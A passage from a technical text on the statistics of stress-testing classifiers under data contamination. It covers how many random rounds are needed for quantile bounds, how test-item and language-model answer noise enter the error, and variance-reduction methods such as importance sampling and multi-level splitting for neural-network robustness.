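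Finding a value close to the true maximum is much harder. Bai and colleagues show that the number of draws needed for this grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Suppose one draw has to come within 0.05 of the worst point in every parameter, and that point is not near the edge. With four parameters, the region to hit has a volume of 0.1⁴, and the engineer needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of hitting it. With ten parameters, the engineer needs about 30 billion. Contamination can alter thousands of values in a test set, so more random rounds can't replace a deliberate search.

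Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC*, call guarantees for all possible values "pessimistic" because the guaranteed performance is usually much worse than the actual worst case. They call sampling "optimistic" because an unsampled case may be worse than all the tested ones. They treat the two approaches as complementary and demonstrate a software package that offers both on a satellite.

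### Bounding both ends

A tester who reports a worst case and a best case can use the lowest and the highest score together. Chen and Zhou give the condition under which the range between them covers at least a share 1 − p of a continuous distribution with confidence 1 − δ:

(1 − p)ᴿ⁻¹ [1 + (R − 1)p] ≤ δ.

For p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.0521 with 92 rounds and just under 0.0500 with 93, so the tester needs 93 rounds. With that many, the range in the running example goes from 0.850 to 0.950 on average. The number of rounds remains manageable for stricter requirements. Chen and Zhou calculate 1,483 draws for p = δ = 0.005 and 9,230 for p = δ = 0.001.

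Covering 95% of the distribution is more than the tester needs for separate bounds on the 5% and 95% quantiles, which have only 90% of the distribution between them. The two bounds are both correct unless all the scores lie above the lower quantile or all lie below the upper one. The probability of an error is

2 × 0.95ᴿ − 0.90ᴿ,

where the last term removes the double counting of tests in which both bounds fail. This probability drops below 5% at 72 rounds. With 59 rounds, each bound has 95% confidence on its own, but the chance that at least one of the two is wrong is 9.5%.

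### More rounds make the bound less conservative

With more than 59 rounds, the tester no longer has to report the lowest score. The m-th lowest score lies at or below the true quantile if at least m rounds do. For a continuous distribution, its confidence is therefore

1 − Σₛ₌₀ᵐ⁻¹ C(R, s) qˢ (1 − q)ᴿ⁻ˢ,

where the sum is the binomial probability that fewer than m rounds score at or below the quantile. For the second-lowest of 93 scores, it is the probability of no such round plus the probability of exactly one, 0.0085 + 0.0415 = 0.0500. For the third-lowest of 124, it is 0.0017 + 0.0113 + 0.0365 = 0.0495. With one round fewer, both sums exceed 0.05.

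The table lists bounds on the 5% quantile with at least 95% confidence. The last two columns use the running example, where the true quantile is 0.867.

| Rounds | Reported score | Confidence | Average share of the distribution below the bound | Average bound | Chance that the bound is at least 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | lowest | 95.2% | 1.7% | 0.854 | 26% |
| 93 | second-lowest | 95.0% | 2.1% | 0.858 | 37% |
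| 124 | third-lowest | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0.859 | 46% |
| 181 | fifth-lowest | 95.1% | 2.7% | 0.861 | 61% |
| 311 | tenth-lowest | 95.0% | 3.2% | 0.863 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 39th-lowest | 95.6% | 3.9% | 0.865 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 464th-lowest | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0.866 | almost 100% |

The confidence is nearly the same in every row, but more rounds bring the bound closer to the quantile. With 59 rounds, the bound on the 5% quantile has on average only 1.7% of the distribution below it. This average share is m/(R + 1) for any continuous distribution.

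The last column shows why conservativeness matters. Suppose a customer accepts the classifier only if the tester can demonstrate a 5% quantile of at least 0.86. The classifier's true quantile is 0.867, which is high enough, but a test with 59 rounds would reject it about three times in four because the lowest score usually falls below 0.86. With 311 rounds, the classifier passes 83% of the time. A developer whose system is only slightly better than required therefore has good reason to run more rounds, whereas 59 may be enough for a system that exceeds the requirement by a wide margin.

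The lowest of 59 scores also varies more between tests than the 39th-lowest of 1,000. In nine tests out of ten, the former lies between 0.837 and 0.867 and the latter between 0.862 and 0.867. For large R, the average bound is about 1.645 standard errors below the quantile. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this distance is 3.48σ/√R, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

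The lowest of 1,000 scores is a poor bound on the 5% quantile. Chen and Zhou warn that a design based on the most extreme sample can be too conservative when a few samples lie far from the rest. Suppose 1% of the rounds in the running example drop to an accuracy of 0.50. The true 5% quantile is then 0.865. The lowest of 1,000 scores is almost certainly 0.50, but the 39th-lowest is about 0.862.

Using a less extreme draw as the bound lowers the confidence, sometimes quickly. Chen and Zhou discuss 8,000 draws and a quantile level of 0.1%. By their formula, the most extreme draw has a confidence of 99.97%, the third most extreme 98.6%, and the fifth about 90%. They suggest choosing the rank to trade performance against risk, and illustrate this with an engineer who has already seen where the samples lie. This is risky because the formula applies to a rank chosen in advance. Moving up to the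 next score because it looks much better invalidates the stated confidence. Moving down does not, since every score below a valid bound is also a valid bound.

### A bound for all quantiles at once

The rules so far require the tester to choose the quantile level before the test. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality removes this requirement. It concerns the largest distance between the true distribution function F and the observed one, F̂, where F̂(x) is the share of the R scores at or below x:

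P(supₓ |F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Rε²).

Here ε is an error in probability, not in accuracy. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

R ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence, limiting the error to 0.05 takes 738 rounds, and limiting it to 0.01 takes 18,445. Bai and colleagues quote the same formula, as a version of the Chernoff bound, for estimating a single probability, such as the share of rounds with accuracy below 0.86. By this formula, checking every threshold at once takes no more rounds than checking one.

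For a tail quantile, though, the inequality is more conservative than the binomial rule. After 738 rounds, the tester knows that F is nowhere more than 0.05 above F̂. F̂ is zero below the lowest score, so F is at most 0.05 there, and the lower bound on the 5% quantile is the lowest of the 738 scores, about 0.837 in the running example. Under the binomial rule, the tester can use the 27th-lowest score as the bound, about 0.864. With 18,445 rounds, the tester can use the 738th-lowest score under the inequality, which averages 0.865. The binomial rule gives the same average bound with 1,000 rounds.

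The inequality requires many rounds in the tail because it allows the same error at every level. The observed share of rounds varies much less in the tails than near the median, so a margin wide enough for the median is much too wide for the tail. The number of rounds the inequality requires also grows with 1/ε², whereas the number required by the rule for the lowest score grows with 1/q.

The inequality is worth using if a tester wants to publish the whole distribution function and let readers pick any quantile, but it offers no advantage for one or two quantiles chosen in advance.

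### Sample sizes for certifying neural networks

Researchers now use similar sample sizes to certify neural networks. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, study the robustness of an input, which is its distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Proving a minimum robustness for every possible input is feasible only for networks with a few hundred parameters, so Blohm and colleagues instead make a statement that holds for most inputs with high confidence.

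They describe each input by two numbers, its robustness and the network's confidence in its own prediction. An input is a counterexample for a pair of thresholds if the network's confidence is at least κ but the robustness is below ρ. The method has three steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of inputs and measure both numbers for each.
2. For every confidence threshold κ, find the lowest robustness among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence, and use it as the bound ρ.
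3. Conclude that a new input with confidence of at least κ falls below this bound with a probability of less than ε/p, where p is a lower limit on the share of inputs that reach the confidence κ.

The second step applies the lowest-score rule to inputs instead of rounds. The formula from the beginning of this section would apply to a single pair of thresholds fixed in advance. But Blohm and colleagues want a guarantee for all pairs simultaneously, so they need an ε-net, which is a sample that contains at least one point from every region of a given kind whose probability is at least ε. Here, each region is the set of counterexamples for one pair of thresholds.

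This generality requires many more samples. With ε = 0.0001, the method requires 989,534 images, while a single pair at the same confidence would require 52,981. With ε = 0.0025, the sample sizes are 31,635 and 2,117. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network. Blohm and colleagues used the same sample sizes for networks with 39,000 and with 9.5 million parameters.

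The third step also needs a limit on p, which the method obtains from an order statistic. Blohm and colleagues choose the statistic's rank with a Chernoff bound, which is simpler but more conservative than the exact binomial sum. With 1,000 scores, the Chernoff bound would permit only the 32nd-lowest as a bound on the 5% quantile, compared with the 39th-lowest for the exact calculation.

Blohm and colleagues tested the method on 40 networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. In 211 of 230 trials, 10,000 unseen test images were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 trials, or 8%, failed this check, although the method's nominal risk of failure was 1%. Part of the excess may be chance, since each trial compared the guarantee with a finite set of test images. They mainly suspect the sampling, because they did not have a million independent images and generated them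 by adding random noise to a smaller set. Many of the failures came from two of the ten experiments, and in one of these, five of the six failures involved the same subset of the data. Without the two experiments, 5 of 180 trials failed, or 2.8%. This figure is somewhat too favorable, because they left out the experiments after seeing the results.

The guarantee also depends on how the tester measures robustness. For the larger samples, Blohm and colleagues used a search that changes an image in small steps until the network classifies it differently. This search can miss a closer counterexample and so overstate robustness. For the smaller samples, they used a verification tool that gives a proven lower limit but takes longer. On the larger of the two digit networks, one run with 31,635 images took about four hours.

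### What the guarantee assumes

The rounds must be independent. If a script reuses random seeds and 59 rounds contain only 30 different draws, the confidence is 79% instead of 95%. Confidence also falls when rounds share conditions. Suppose a tester draws the dirt on a lens once for every ten rounds, and the dirt almost completely determines the accuracy. Sixty rounds then contain little more information than six, and the confidence in the lowest score is about 26%. The tester can prevent this by redrawing every random part of the recipe in each round.

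The contamination must follow the distribution that the tester has stated, because a larger sample doesn't correct a wrong distribution. Bai and colleagues illustrate how much the estimate depends on this choice with two extreme distributions for the same system. The estimated probability of failure is 0 when the distribution never produces a harmful value and 1 when it produces only harmful values.

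Blohm and colleagues calculate how much a limited error in the distribution weakens their guarantee. They measure the error by the total variation distance Λ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The bound ε/p becomes

(ε + Λ) / (p − Λ).

With their values ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, the original bound is 1%. A distance of 0.001 raises it to 12%, and a distance of 0.005 raises it above 100%, which makes it uninformative.

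A quantile bound is less sensitive to the distance Λ between the recipe and real contamination. If at most 5% of rounds under the recipe score below the bound, at most a share 0.05 + Λ of real rounds do. A tester who expects Λ to be at most 0.02 can compensate by bounding the 3% quantile under the recipe, which takes 99 rounds at 95% confidence instead of 59. If Λ may be 0.05 or more, no number of rounds guarantees a bound on the real 5% quantile. Λ is hard to know because this requires data about real contamination.

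The tester must also not stop, restart or select rounds because of the results. A tester who dislikes the lowest score after 59 rounds might discard those rounds and run another 59. If the tester runs five such tests and reports only the best, the reported bound lies above the true quantile 22% of the time.

Adding rounds without discarding any is safer if the tester keeps to the same rank. The score at any fixed rank, such as the lowest or second-lowest, can't rise as rounds are added, so a bound that was correct at first remains correct. The tester loses this protection by moving up the list as rounds accumulate. Suppose a tester looks at the lowest score after 59 rounds, the second-lowest after 93 and the third-lowest after 124, and reports whichever is highest. Each bound alone has a 5% risk of error, but the reported one is wrong 9.3% of the time. A tester who plans three looks can keep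 the total risk below 5% by choosing ranks that give each look at least 98.4% confidence.

Some stopping rules don't weaken the guarantee. Chen and Zhou consider sampling until a fixed number of draws satisfy a condition. The guarantee still holds for those draws, even though the total number of draws is random. A tester whose evaluation script crashes in a fifth of the rounds can therefore continue until 59 rounds are complete, which takes about 74 attempts on average. The guarantee then covers only rounds that don't crash. If the contamination itself causes the crashes, for example because the model can't process a missing value, the excluded rounds may be the worst ones. The tester should then keep them and score the affected items as wrong.

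## The error that comes from the test items

The quantiles and bounds so far apply to one fixed test set. Its n items are only a sample of the inputs that the system will meet, so each round's score is itself an estimate. Suppose now that the normal distribution of the example, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.02, describes the accuracy over all such inputs, and that the tester picks the test items from them at random. In a round where the accuracy over all inputs is A, the score on n items has a standard error of

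√(A(1 − A)/n).

With A = 0.90 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0095. How it affects the quantiles depends on whether the tester uses the same items in every round.

### The same items in every round

If the 1,000 items are harder than average, they lower the score in every round. The 5% quantile, the mean and the 95% quantile all shift together, with a standard error of about 0.0095. With 200 rounds, the contamination draws give the 5% quantile a further standard error of 0.0030, for a total of √(0.0095² + 0.0030²) ≈ 0.0100. An unlimited number of rounds would reduce the total only to 0.0095. Reducing the item error to 0.0030 would take about 10,000 items.

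This shift can't be detected from the scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise in a language model's score into prediction noise, which comes from varying answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs on the same questions show only the prediction noise. Wang imagines two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Repeating the test would reproduce the difference exactly, but a new set of questions would typically change each score by about 5.

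A tolerance bound with 95% confidence also holds only for the test set used. At an accuracy of 0.867, the item error is 0.0107, and combining it with the error from 200 rounds gives 0.0111. An approximate 95% lower bound that allows for both errors is 0.867 − 1.645 × 0.0111, or about 0.849. Without the item error, it would be 0.862.

The shift isn't exactly the same for all scores, so the choice of test items also adds error to the distance between the two quantiles. Suppose the classifier gets 6.6% of all inputs right in a round at the 95% quantile and wrong in a round at the 5% quantile, and no inputs change the other way. The share of such inputs among 1,000 test items has a standard error of 0.0079, nearly twice the standard error of 0.0041 in the distance that comes from using 200 rounds.

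### Related items

The formula for the item error assumes independent items, but test sets often contain groups of related ones, such as several questions about the same text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for such data:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

SE₀ is the standard error for independent items, sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive.

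On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, implements these calculations. Its documentation links Miller's roughly threefold increase on DROP to repeated answers to the same item, but the increase comes from different questions about shared passages.

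If items come in groups of m and the results within each group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 1,000 items in the example form groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the item error rises from 0.0095 to 0.018. The test set is as informative as 270 independent items.

### New items in every round

Suppose instead that the tester draws 200 new items for each round. Some rounds get easy items and others hard ones, so the item errors no longer shift all the scores together. They widen the distribution. The observed variance is the sum of the true variance and the item variance,

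0.02² + 0.09/200 = 0.00085,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.029 instead of 0.020. The apparent 5% quantile is 0.90 − 1.645 × 0.029 ≈ 0.852 instead of 0.867, and the apparent 95% quantile is 0.948 instead of 0.933. More rounds only make the tester more certain of the wrong values. With 10,000 rounds, the estimates would cluster around 0.852 with a standard error of 0.0006.

However, 0.852 is the right value for a clinic that processes 200 records a day and wants to know the accuracy on a bad day. It is too low only as an estimate of long-run accuracy, such as that of a poor sensor.

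Banks face the same problem when they simulate the losses of a portfolio. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, consider a simulation that draws a state of the market, which corresponds to a round, and then estimates the loss in that state from a number of random samples, which correspond to test items. They show that the resulting bias in a quantile shrinks approximately in proportion to 1 divided by the number of samples. For the 5% quantile in the example, their formula gives

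bias ≈ −1.645 × 0.09/(2 × 0.02 × n) = −3.7/n.

At n = 1,000 this is −0.0037, close to the exact value of −0.0035. At n = 200 it is −0.0185, somewhat larger in magnitude than the exact value of −0.015.

Noise usually pushes tail quantiles outward, but it can also push them inward. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) cites a finding by Kim and Hardy that nobody can tell the direction of the bias without knowing something about the distribution. The bias is inward for the occasionally failing device from earlier, whose accuracy is about 0.689 in one round out of ten and far higher in the rest. With 200 new items per round, the scores of the failed rounds spread out around 0.689. The 8% quantile lies in the upper part of this cluster, so it rises from 0.689 to about 0.716 and makes the device look better than it is.

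### Subtracting the noise

The tester can estimate the item variance from the scores and subtract it. For items that are simply right or wrong, the corrected variance is

σ̂² = s² − average of Sᵣ(1 − Sᵣ)/(n − 1),

where s² is the variance of the R scores and Sᵣ is the score of round r. With 200 items per round, this gives about 0.00085 − 0.00045 = 0.00040, which restores the standard deviation of 0.02. The tester then moves every score towards the mean by the factor σ̂/s, here 0.69. The apparent quantile of 0.852 becomes 0.90 − 0.69 × 0.048 ≈ 0.867.

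The correction is itself uncertain. With 200 rounds, s² has a standard error of 10%, so σ̂ typically comes out between 0.018 and 0.022. With only 50 items per round, the item variance is more than four times the true variance, and subtracting it from s² gives a negative result in about 3% of tests. A negative result means the data are too noisy to show how much the contamination affects the score.

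Moving the scores towards the mean also assumes that the noise changes the width of the distribution but not its shape, which is approximately true for a bell curve but false for a distribution with two clusters. The subtraction also needs independent items. If the 200 items form groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the formula subtracts too little, and σ̂ is 0.040, twice the true value. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists similar conditions for splitting the variance of language-model scores. The separate effects must be independent, and interactions, such as a prompt wording that suits some items better than others, need their own terms.

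Gordy and Juneja avoid the assumption about shape with a jackknife over the inner samples. They develop it for tail probabilities and note that parallel methods apply to quantiles. Adapted to test items, the tester splits each round's items into two halves, estimates the quantile from the scores of each half, and computes

2 × (quantile from all items) − (average of the two half-quantiles).

The estimate from each half has twice the bias of the estimate from the whole, so the bias largely cancels. With 200 items per round, the corrected estimate is about 2 × 0.852 − 0.841 = 0.863, and with 1,000 items it is 0.867. The jackknife also adds variance. In one of Gordy and Juneja's calculations for a tail probability, it removed nearly all the bias and increased the standard deviation by 23%. They recommend two sections, because more sections reduce the bias only slightly more and add much more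 variance.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the tester can run 100,000 evaluations, each scoring one item once. The table compares ways to divide them between rounds and items when the tester estimates the example's 5% quantile without correction. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and standard error. When every round uses the same items, the calculation treats the item error as a single shift shared by all rounds.

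| Rounds | Items per round | Same items: typical error | New items: bias | New items: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0300 | −0.0264 | 0.0265 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.0213 | −0.0151 | 0.0153 |
| 200 | 500 | 0.0137 | −0.0067 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0104 | −0.0035 | 0.0058 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.0090 | −0.0018 | 0.0065 |

Many rounds on few items are a poor use of the budget in both designs. The best division is about 44 rounds of 2,250 items if every round uses the same items, and about 87 rounds of 1,150 if each round uses new ones. New items give a smaller error, but they require 100,000 items with known correct answers instead of 2,250. Most testers are limited more by labelled data than by computing time, so they should use every item they have in every round.

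The best way to divide a growing budget also depends on whether every round uses the same items or new ones. With the same items, the squared error from the items falls in proportion to 1/n and the squared error from the rounds in proportion to 1/R, so four times the budget doubles both n and R. With new items, the squared bias falls faster, in proportion to 1/n². Gordy and Juneja show that the number of items per round should then grow with the cube root of the budget and the number of rounds with its two-thirds power, so eight times the budget doubles the items per round and quadruples the rounds.

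Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015), in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*, computed the best way to divide a budget between outer draws and inner samples when estimating a 95% quantile. With a budget of 10,000, it was 865 outer draws with 12 inner samples each, and with 10 million it was 86,491 draws with 116 samples each. Their intervals, which correct for the bias, contained the true quantile in 93.9% to 95.5% of 1,000 repetitions, close to the intended 95%. Inner samples this small would not suit a tester, because in their example one inner sample has the same variance as the quantity of interest, whereas the result on one test item has 225 times the variance of the accuracy between rounds.

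If the tester subtracts the noise, n no longer has to grow. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) cites a 2011 result that, when estimating a variance this way, the best inner sample size is a constant and the rest of the budget should go to outer draws. In the example, the constant is 225 items, where the item variance equals the true variance.

### Resampling rounds and items together

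A bootstrap over rounds leaves the test set unchanged, so its standard error doesn't include the item error. When every round uses the same items, the results form a table with a row for each round and a column for each item, and the tester can resample both:

1. Draw R rounds and n items with replacement, independently of each other.
2. Count each result once for every pairing. If a round comes up twice and an item three times, the result of that item in that round counts six times.
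3. Compute the accuracy of each drawn round on the drawn items, and take the quantile of these accuracies.
4. Repeat these steps many times, and compute the standard error as in the bootstrap over rounds.

If the items come in groups, the tester draws whole groups.

Statisticians call this the pigeonhole bootstrap, and it is not exact, even for a mean. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof by McCullagh that no exact bootstrap exists for such tables, and reports that resampling rows and columns separately slightly overstates the variance. According to *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), the excess is twice the variance from a bootstrap that treats all the results as independent. With 200 rounds on 1,000 items, the excess is about 1% of the variance of the mean accuracy.

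Drawing items with replacement also distorts quantile estimates, because it adds noise to every round. In the earlier example with independent contamination of 1,000 items, resampling the items raises the standard deviation of accuracy across rounds from 0.0067 to 0.0095, so the bootstrap quantiles centre on 0.887 instead of 0.891. The tester should therefore centre the interval on the original estimate instead of reading its ends from the bootstrap quantiles. The problem is negligible with a shared severity and a large test set.

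When every round has new items, the tester should resample only the rounds, because their scores already contain the item noise. Resampling the items within each round would add that noise a second time. With 200 items per round, this would centre the bootstrap quantiles on 0.841, which is further from the true 0.867 than the uncorrected estimate of 0.852.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes the same double counting in its own bootstrap, which resamples programming problems and then repeated runs of a language model on each problem. The paper estimates a mean, and in its simulations the double counting widened the intervals by only 0.3% to 4.8%.

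### Systems that answer differently each time

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same contaminated input can get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. This adds to the variation between rounds even when the items stay the same. Zhou and colleagues measured it by giving 16 models 99 programming problems, with two versions of the instructions and five runs for each. With the more detailed instructions, a model solved all five runs or failed all five on an average of 79.7% of the problems.

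Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that solved 86.7%, had an average variance of 0.039 between runs on the same problem. In the example, this variance would lower the apparent 5% quantile by about 0.002 with 1,000 items and from 0.867 to 0.854 with 100 items. A user who asks each question once will experience this variation, so a tester who wants to describe such use should leave it in. A tester who wants to isolate the effect of the contamination can instead save the contaminated inputs of each round and run the system on them twice. Half the average squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance from the system's randomness, which the tester can subtract like the item variance.

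Another option is to average several answers to each item. Miller calculates that if the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and six reduce it by five-ninths. No number of answers reduces it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested would benefit less. For the median model, unlimited answers would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. Averaging helps more in comparisons of two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out. In these comparisons, Wang finds that prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question, typically exceeds data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

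Repetition can still be worthwhile if new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of answers per item as

K = √(w c₁/(b c₂)),

where w is the variance between answers to the same item, b is the variance between items, c₁ is the cost of a new item and c₂ the cost of an answer. With their data, repetition starts to pay when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 answers. They also show how misleading it is to treat all 495 results of a model as independent. The resulting intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems.

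These figures come from one set of problems at a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against lowering the temperature further to remove the noise. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero turns every probability of success above one half into a certain success and every lower one into a certain failure. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers to the same questions can't reduce it. The tester would also be measuring the model at a setting that its users may never choose.

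## Ways to estimate the quantile with fewer evaluations

Halving the standard error of a quantile estimate takes four times as many plain random rounds. A tester who knows how the contamination arises, or how the test items respond to it, can often get the same precision with fewer rounds. The usual approach is to estimate the distribution function F more precisely and then find the score at which the estimate reaches q. Dong and Nakayama point out that the density in the variance formula is the same for every method, so a method that cuts the variance of the estimated tail probability to a tenth also cuts the variance of the quantile estimate to a tenth.

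### Importance sampling

In 100 rounds of plain sampling, only about five score at or below the 5% quantile. Importance sampling draws severe contamination more often and weights each round to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose that each round has a severity Z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the accuracy is 0.90 − 0.02 Z. This reproduces the running example, and a round scores 0.867 or lower when Z is at least 1.645. The tester now draws Z from a normal distribution with mean θ = 1.645 instead, so half of the rounds score 0.867 or lower. The weight of a round is the original density of its severity divided by the new one:

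w(Z) = exp(−θZ + θ²/2).

At Z = 1.645 the weight is 0.26, because the new distribution produces severities near this value about four times as often as the original. The estimate of F(x) is the sum of the weights of all rounds with a score of x or lower, divided by R. To find the 5% quantile, the tester sorts the scores and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest score, until the sum reaches 5% of R.

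A plain round contributes a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to the estimated tail probability. A shifted round contributes

exp(θ²) × P(Z ≥ 1.645 + θ) − 0.05² = 14.96 × 0.000501 − 0.0025 ≈ 0.0050,

where Z again has its original distribution. This is about 9.5 times less, so 100 shifted rounds are as precise as 950 plain ones, and the standard error of the quantile falls from 0.0042 to 0.0014.

If accuracy depended only on a single severity in a known direction, the tester could find the quantile with one round at Z = 1.645, without sampling. Importance sampling is useful when other sources of chance also affect the score, but it then saves fewer evaluations. If severity explains only half of the variance in accuracy, the best shift reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2.1, but shifting the severity until the average accuracy is 0.867 increases it by a factor of 2.3.

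### What a bad shift does

Even when severity explains all the variation in performance, the gain depends on the shift. The table gives the variance of the estimated 5% tail probability for several shifts in the example.

| Shift θ | Average accuracy of the drawn rounds | Variance compared with plain rounds |
|---|---|---|
| −1.645 | 0.933 | 157 times larger |
| 0 | 0.900 | the same |
| 1.645 | 0.867 | 9.5 times smaller |
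| 1.9 | 0.862 | 10 times smaller |
| 3 | 0.840 | 4.2 times smaller |
| 4 | 0.820 | 1.5 times larger |
| 5 | 0.800 | 23 times larger |

With θ = 5, nearly all the rounds score far below the 5% quantile and have tiny weights. The weights of 100 such rounds usually add up to less than 5% of R, so the tester can do no better than report the mildest round's score, about 0.85. With θ = −1.645, the tester has shifted the severity the wrong way, and there is a 95% chance that none of the 100 rounds scores 0.867 or lower. The lowest score is then about 0.883, and its large weight makes it the estimated quantile.

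Either mistake may go unnoticed in the scores, because the rounds that would have shown it are missing. A simple protection is to draw half of the rounds from the original distribution and half from the shifted one, and to compute the weights from the mixture of the two. No weight can then exceed 2, so the variance is at most about twice that of plain rounds, however bad the shift. With the right shift, the variance is four to five times smaller than that of plain rounds.

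The best-case quantile needs a separate shift. By symmetry, the shift that makes the estimate of the 5% quantile precise multiplies the variance of the estimated upper tail probability by 157. If the tester shifts 50 rounds in each direction and estimates each quantile from the rounds shifted toward it, the variance of each estimated tail probability is 4.7 times smaller than with 100 unshifted rounds.

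Dong and Nakayama tested importance sampling on the project-duration problem described earlier, with 640 simulations per estimate. They had designed the shift for high quantiles, and it reduced the mean squared error of the 95% quantile estimate by a factor of 5.1, but that of the 60% quantile estimate by a factor of only 1.09. They warn that a poor choice of distribution can produce infinite variance.

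### Stratified sampling and conditional Monte Carlo

Stratified sampling spreads the severities evenly instead of shifting them. The tester divides the severity distribution into 100 equally likely intervals and draws one round from each. If severity alone determines accuracy, exactly five rounds score at or below the 5% quantile, and the fifth-lowest score always lies between 0.865 and 0.867. The method can't increase the large-sample variance of the estimate if each interval's share of the rounds equals its probability. However, it removes only the chance variation in severity, so it helps little when most of the variation in accuracy has other sources.

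Conditional Monte Carlo removes the other part of the variance. The tester draws a severity and calculates the probability that a round at that severity would score x or lower, without running the round. The average of these probabilities over all the draws estimates F(x). This estimate never has a higher variance than counting the scores at or below x, because the calculation averages exactly over the randomness that remains once the severity is fixed. The method requires a formula for the distribution of the score at a given severity, which a tester rarely has.

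The table compares the methods for normally distributed scores and shows how many times smaller the variance of the estimated 5% tail probability becomes.

| Share of the variance that severity explains | Importance sampling, best shift | Stratified sampling, many intervals | Conditional Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | no practical limit | 1 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

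Stratified sampling and conditional Monte Carlo work well together because they remove different parts of the variance. Dong and Nakayama combined conditional Monte Carlo with Latin hypercube sampling, which stratifies each random input separately. For the 95% quantile, conditional Monte Carlo alone reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 1.3, and Latin hypercube sampling alone reduced it by a factor of 2.2. Together they reduced it by a factor of 3.1, slightly more than the product of the two separate factors.

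In one common case, contamination always changes an item in the same way, such as by setting one sensor reading to zero, so the item has only two possible results. The tester can then get the necessary probabilities by running the classifier on each of the 1,000 items once clean and once contaminated. After these 2,000 predictions, the tester can score any round by looking up each item's result, so 100,000 further rounds require no more predictions. This doesn't work if noise changes the values differently each time or if the system's answers are partly random.

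### Splitting for rare failures

Shifting becomes much harder when contamination consists of thousands of separate errors. If each of d independent normal errors has its mean shifted by δ standard deviations, the average squared weight is exp(dδ²). With 1,000 features and a shift of only 0.1 in each, this average is about 22,000. Most rounds then have weights close to zero, and a few dominate the estimate. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) rejected importance sampling for this reason and adapted multi-level splitting, a method that dates from 1951.

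They wanted the probability that random noise makes a neural network violate a requirement, such as classifying a given image correctly. For each noisy input they computed a number that shows how close the network is to failure. For an image, this is the network's score for the strongest wrong class minus its score for the correct class, so the network fails when the number reaches zero. The method then approaches failure in stages:

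1. Draw N noisy inputs and find the threshold that the 10% closest to failure reach.
2. Discard the other 90% and fill their places with copies of the survivors.
3. Change every copy by many small random moves that preserve the noise distribution, and reject any move that falls back below the threshold.
4. Find a new threshold for the new inputs in the same way, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

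The estimated probability of failure is the product of the shares that survived each stage. If 10% survived each of the first five stages and 40% reached failure in the last, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or 4 in a million.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had established that 172 of 500 requirements could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed the eight rarest even with 10 billion samples. A plain sampling estimate took about three minutes, and a typical splitting run took about three seconds. On a much larger image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, while drawing five million plain samples took an hour.

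The copies start out identical and need many moves to become nearly independent. Webb and colleagues used up to 2,000 moves per stage for images. They found that keeping a larger share, such as half, of the inputs at each stage biased the estimates. The method stops when the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, so it can't distinguish an extremely rare failure from an impossible one. They therefore advise against relying on it when an adversary chooses the inputs.

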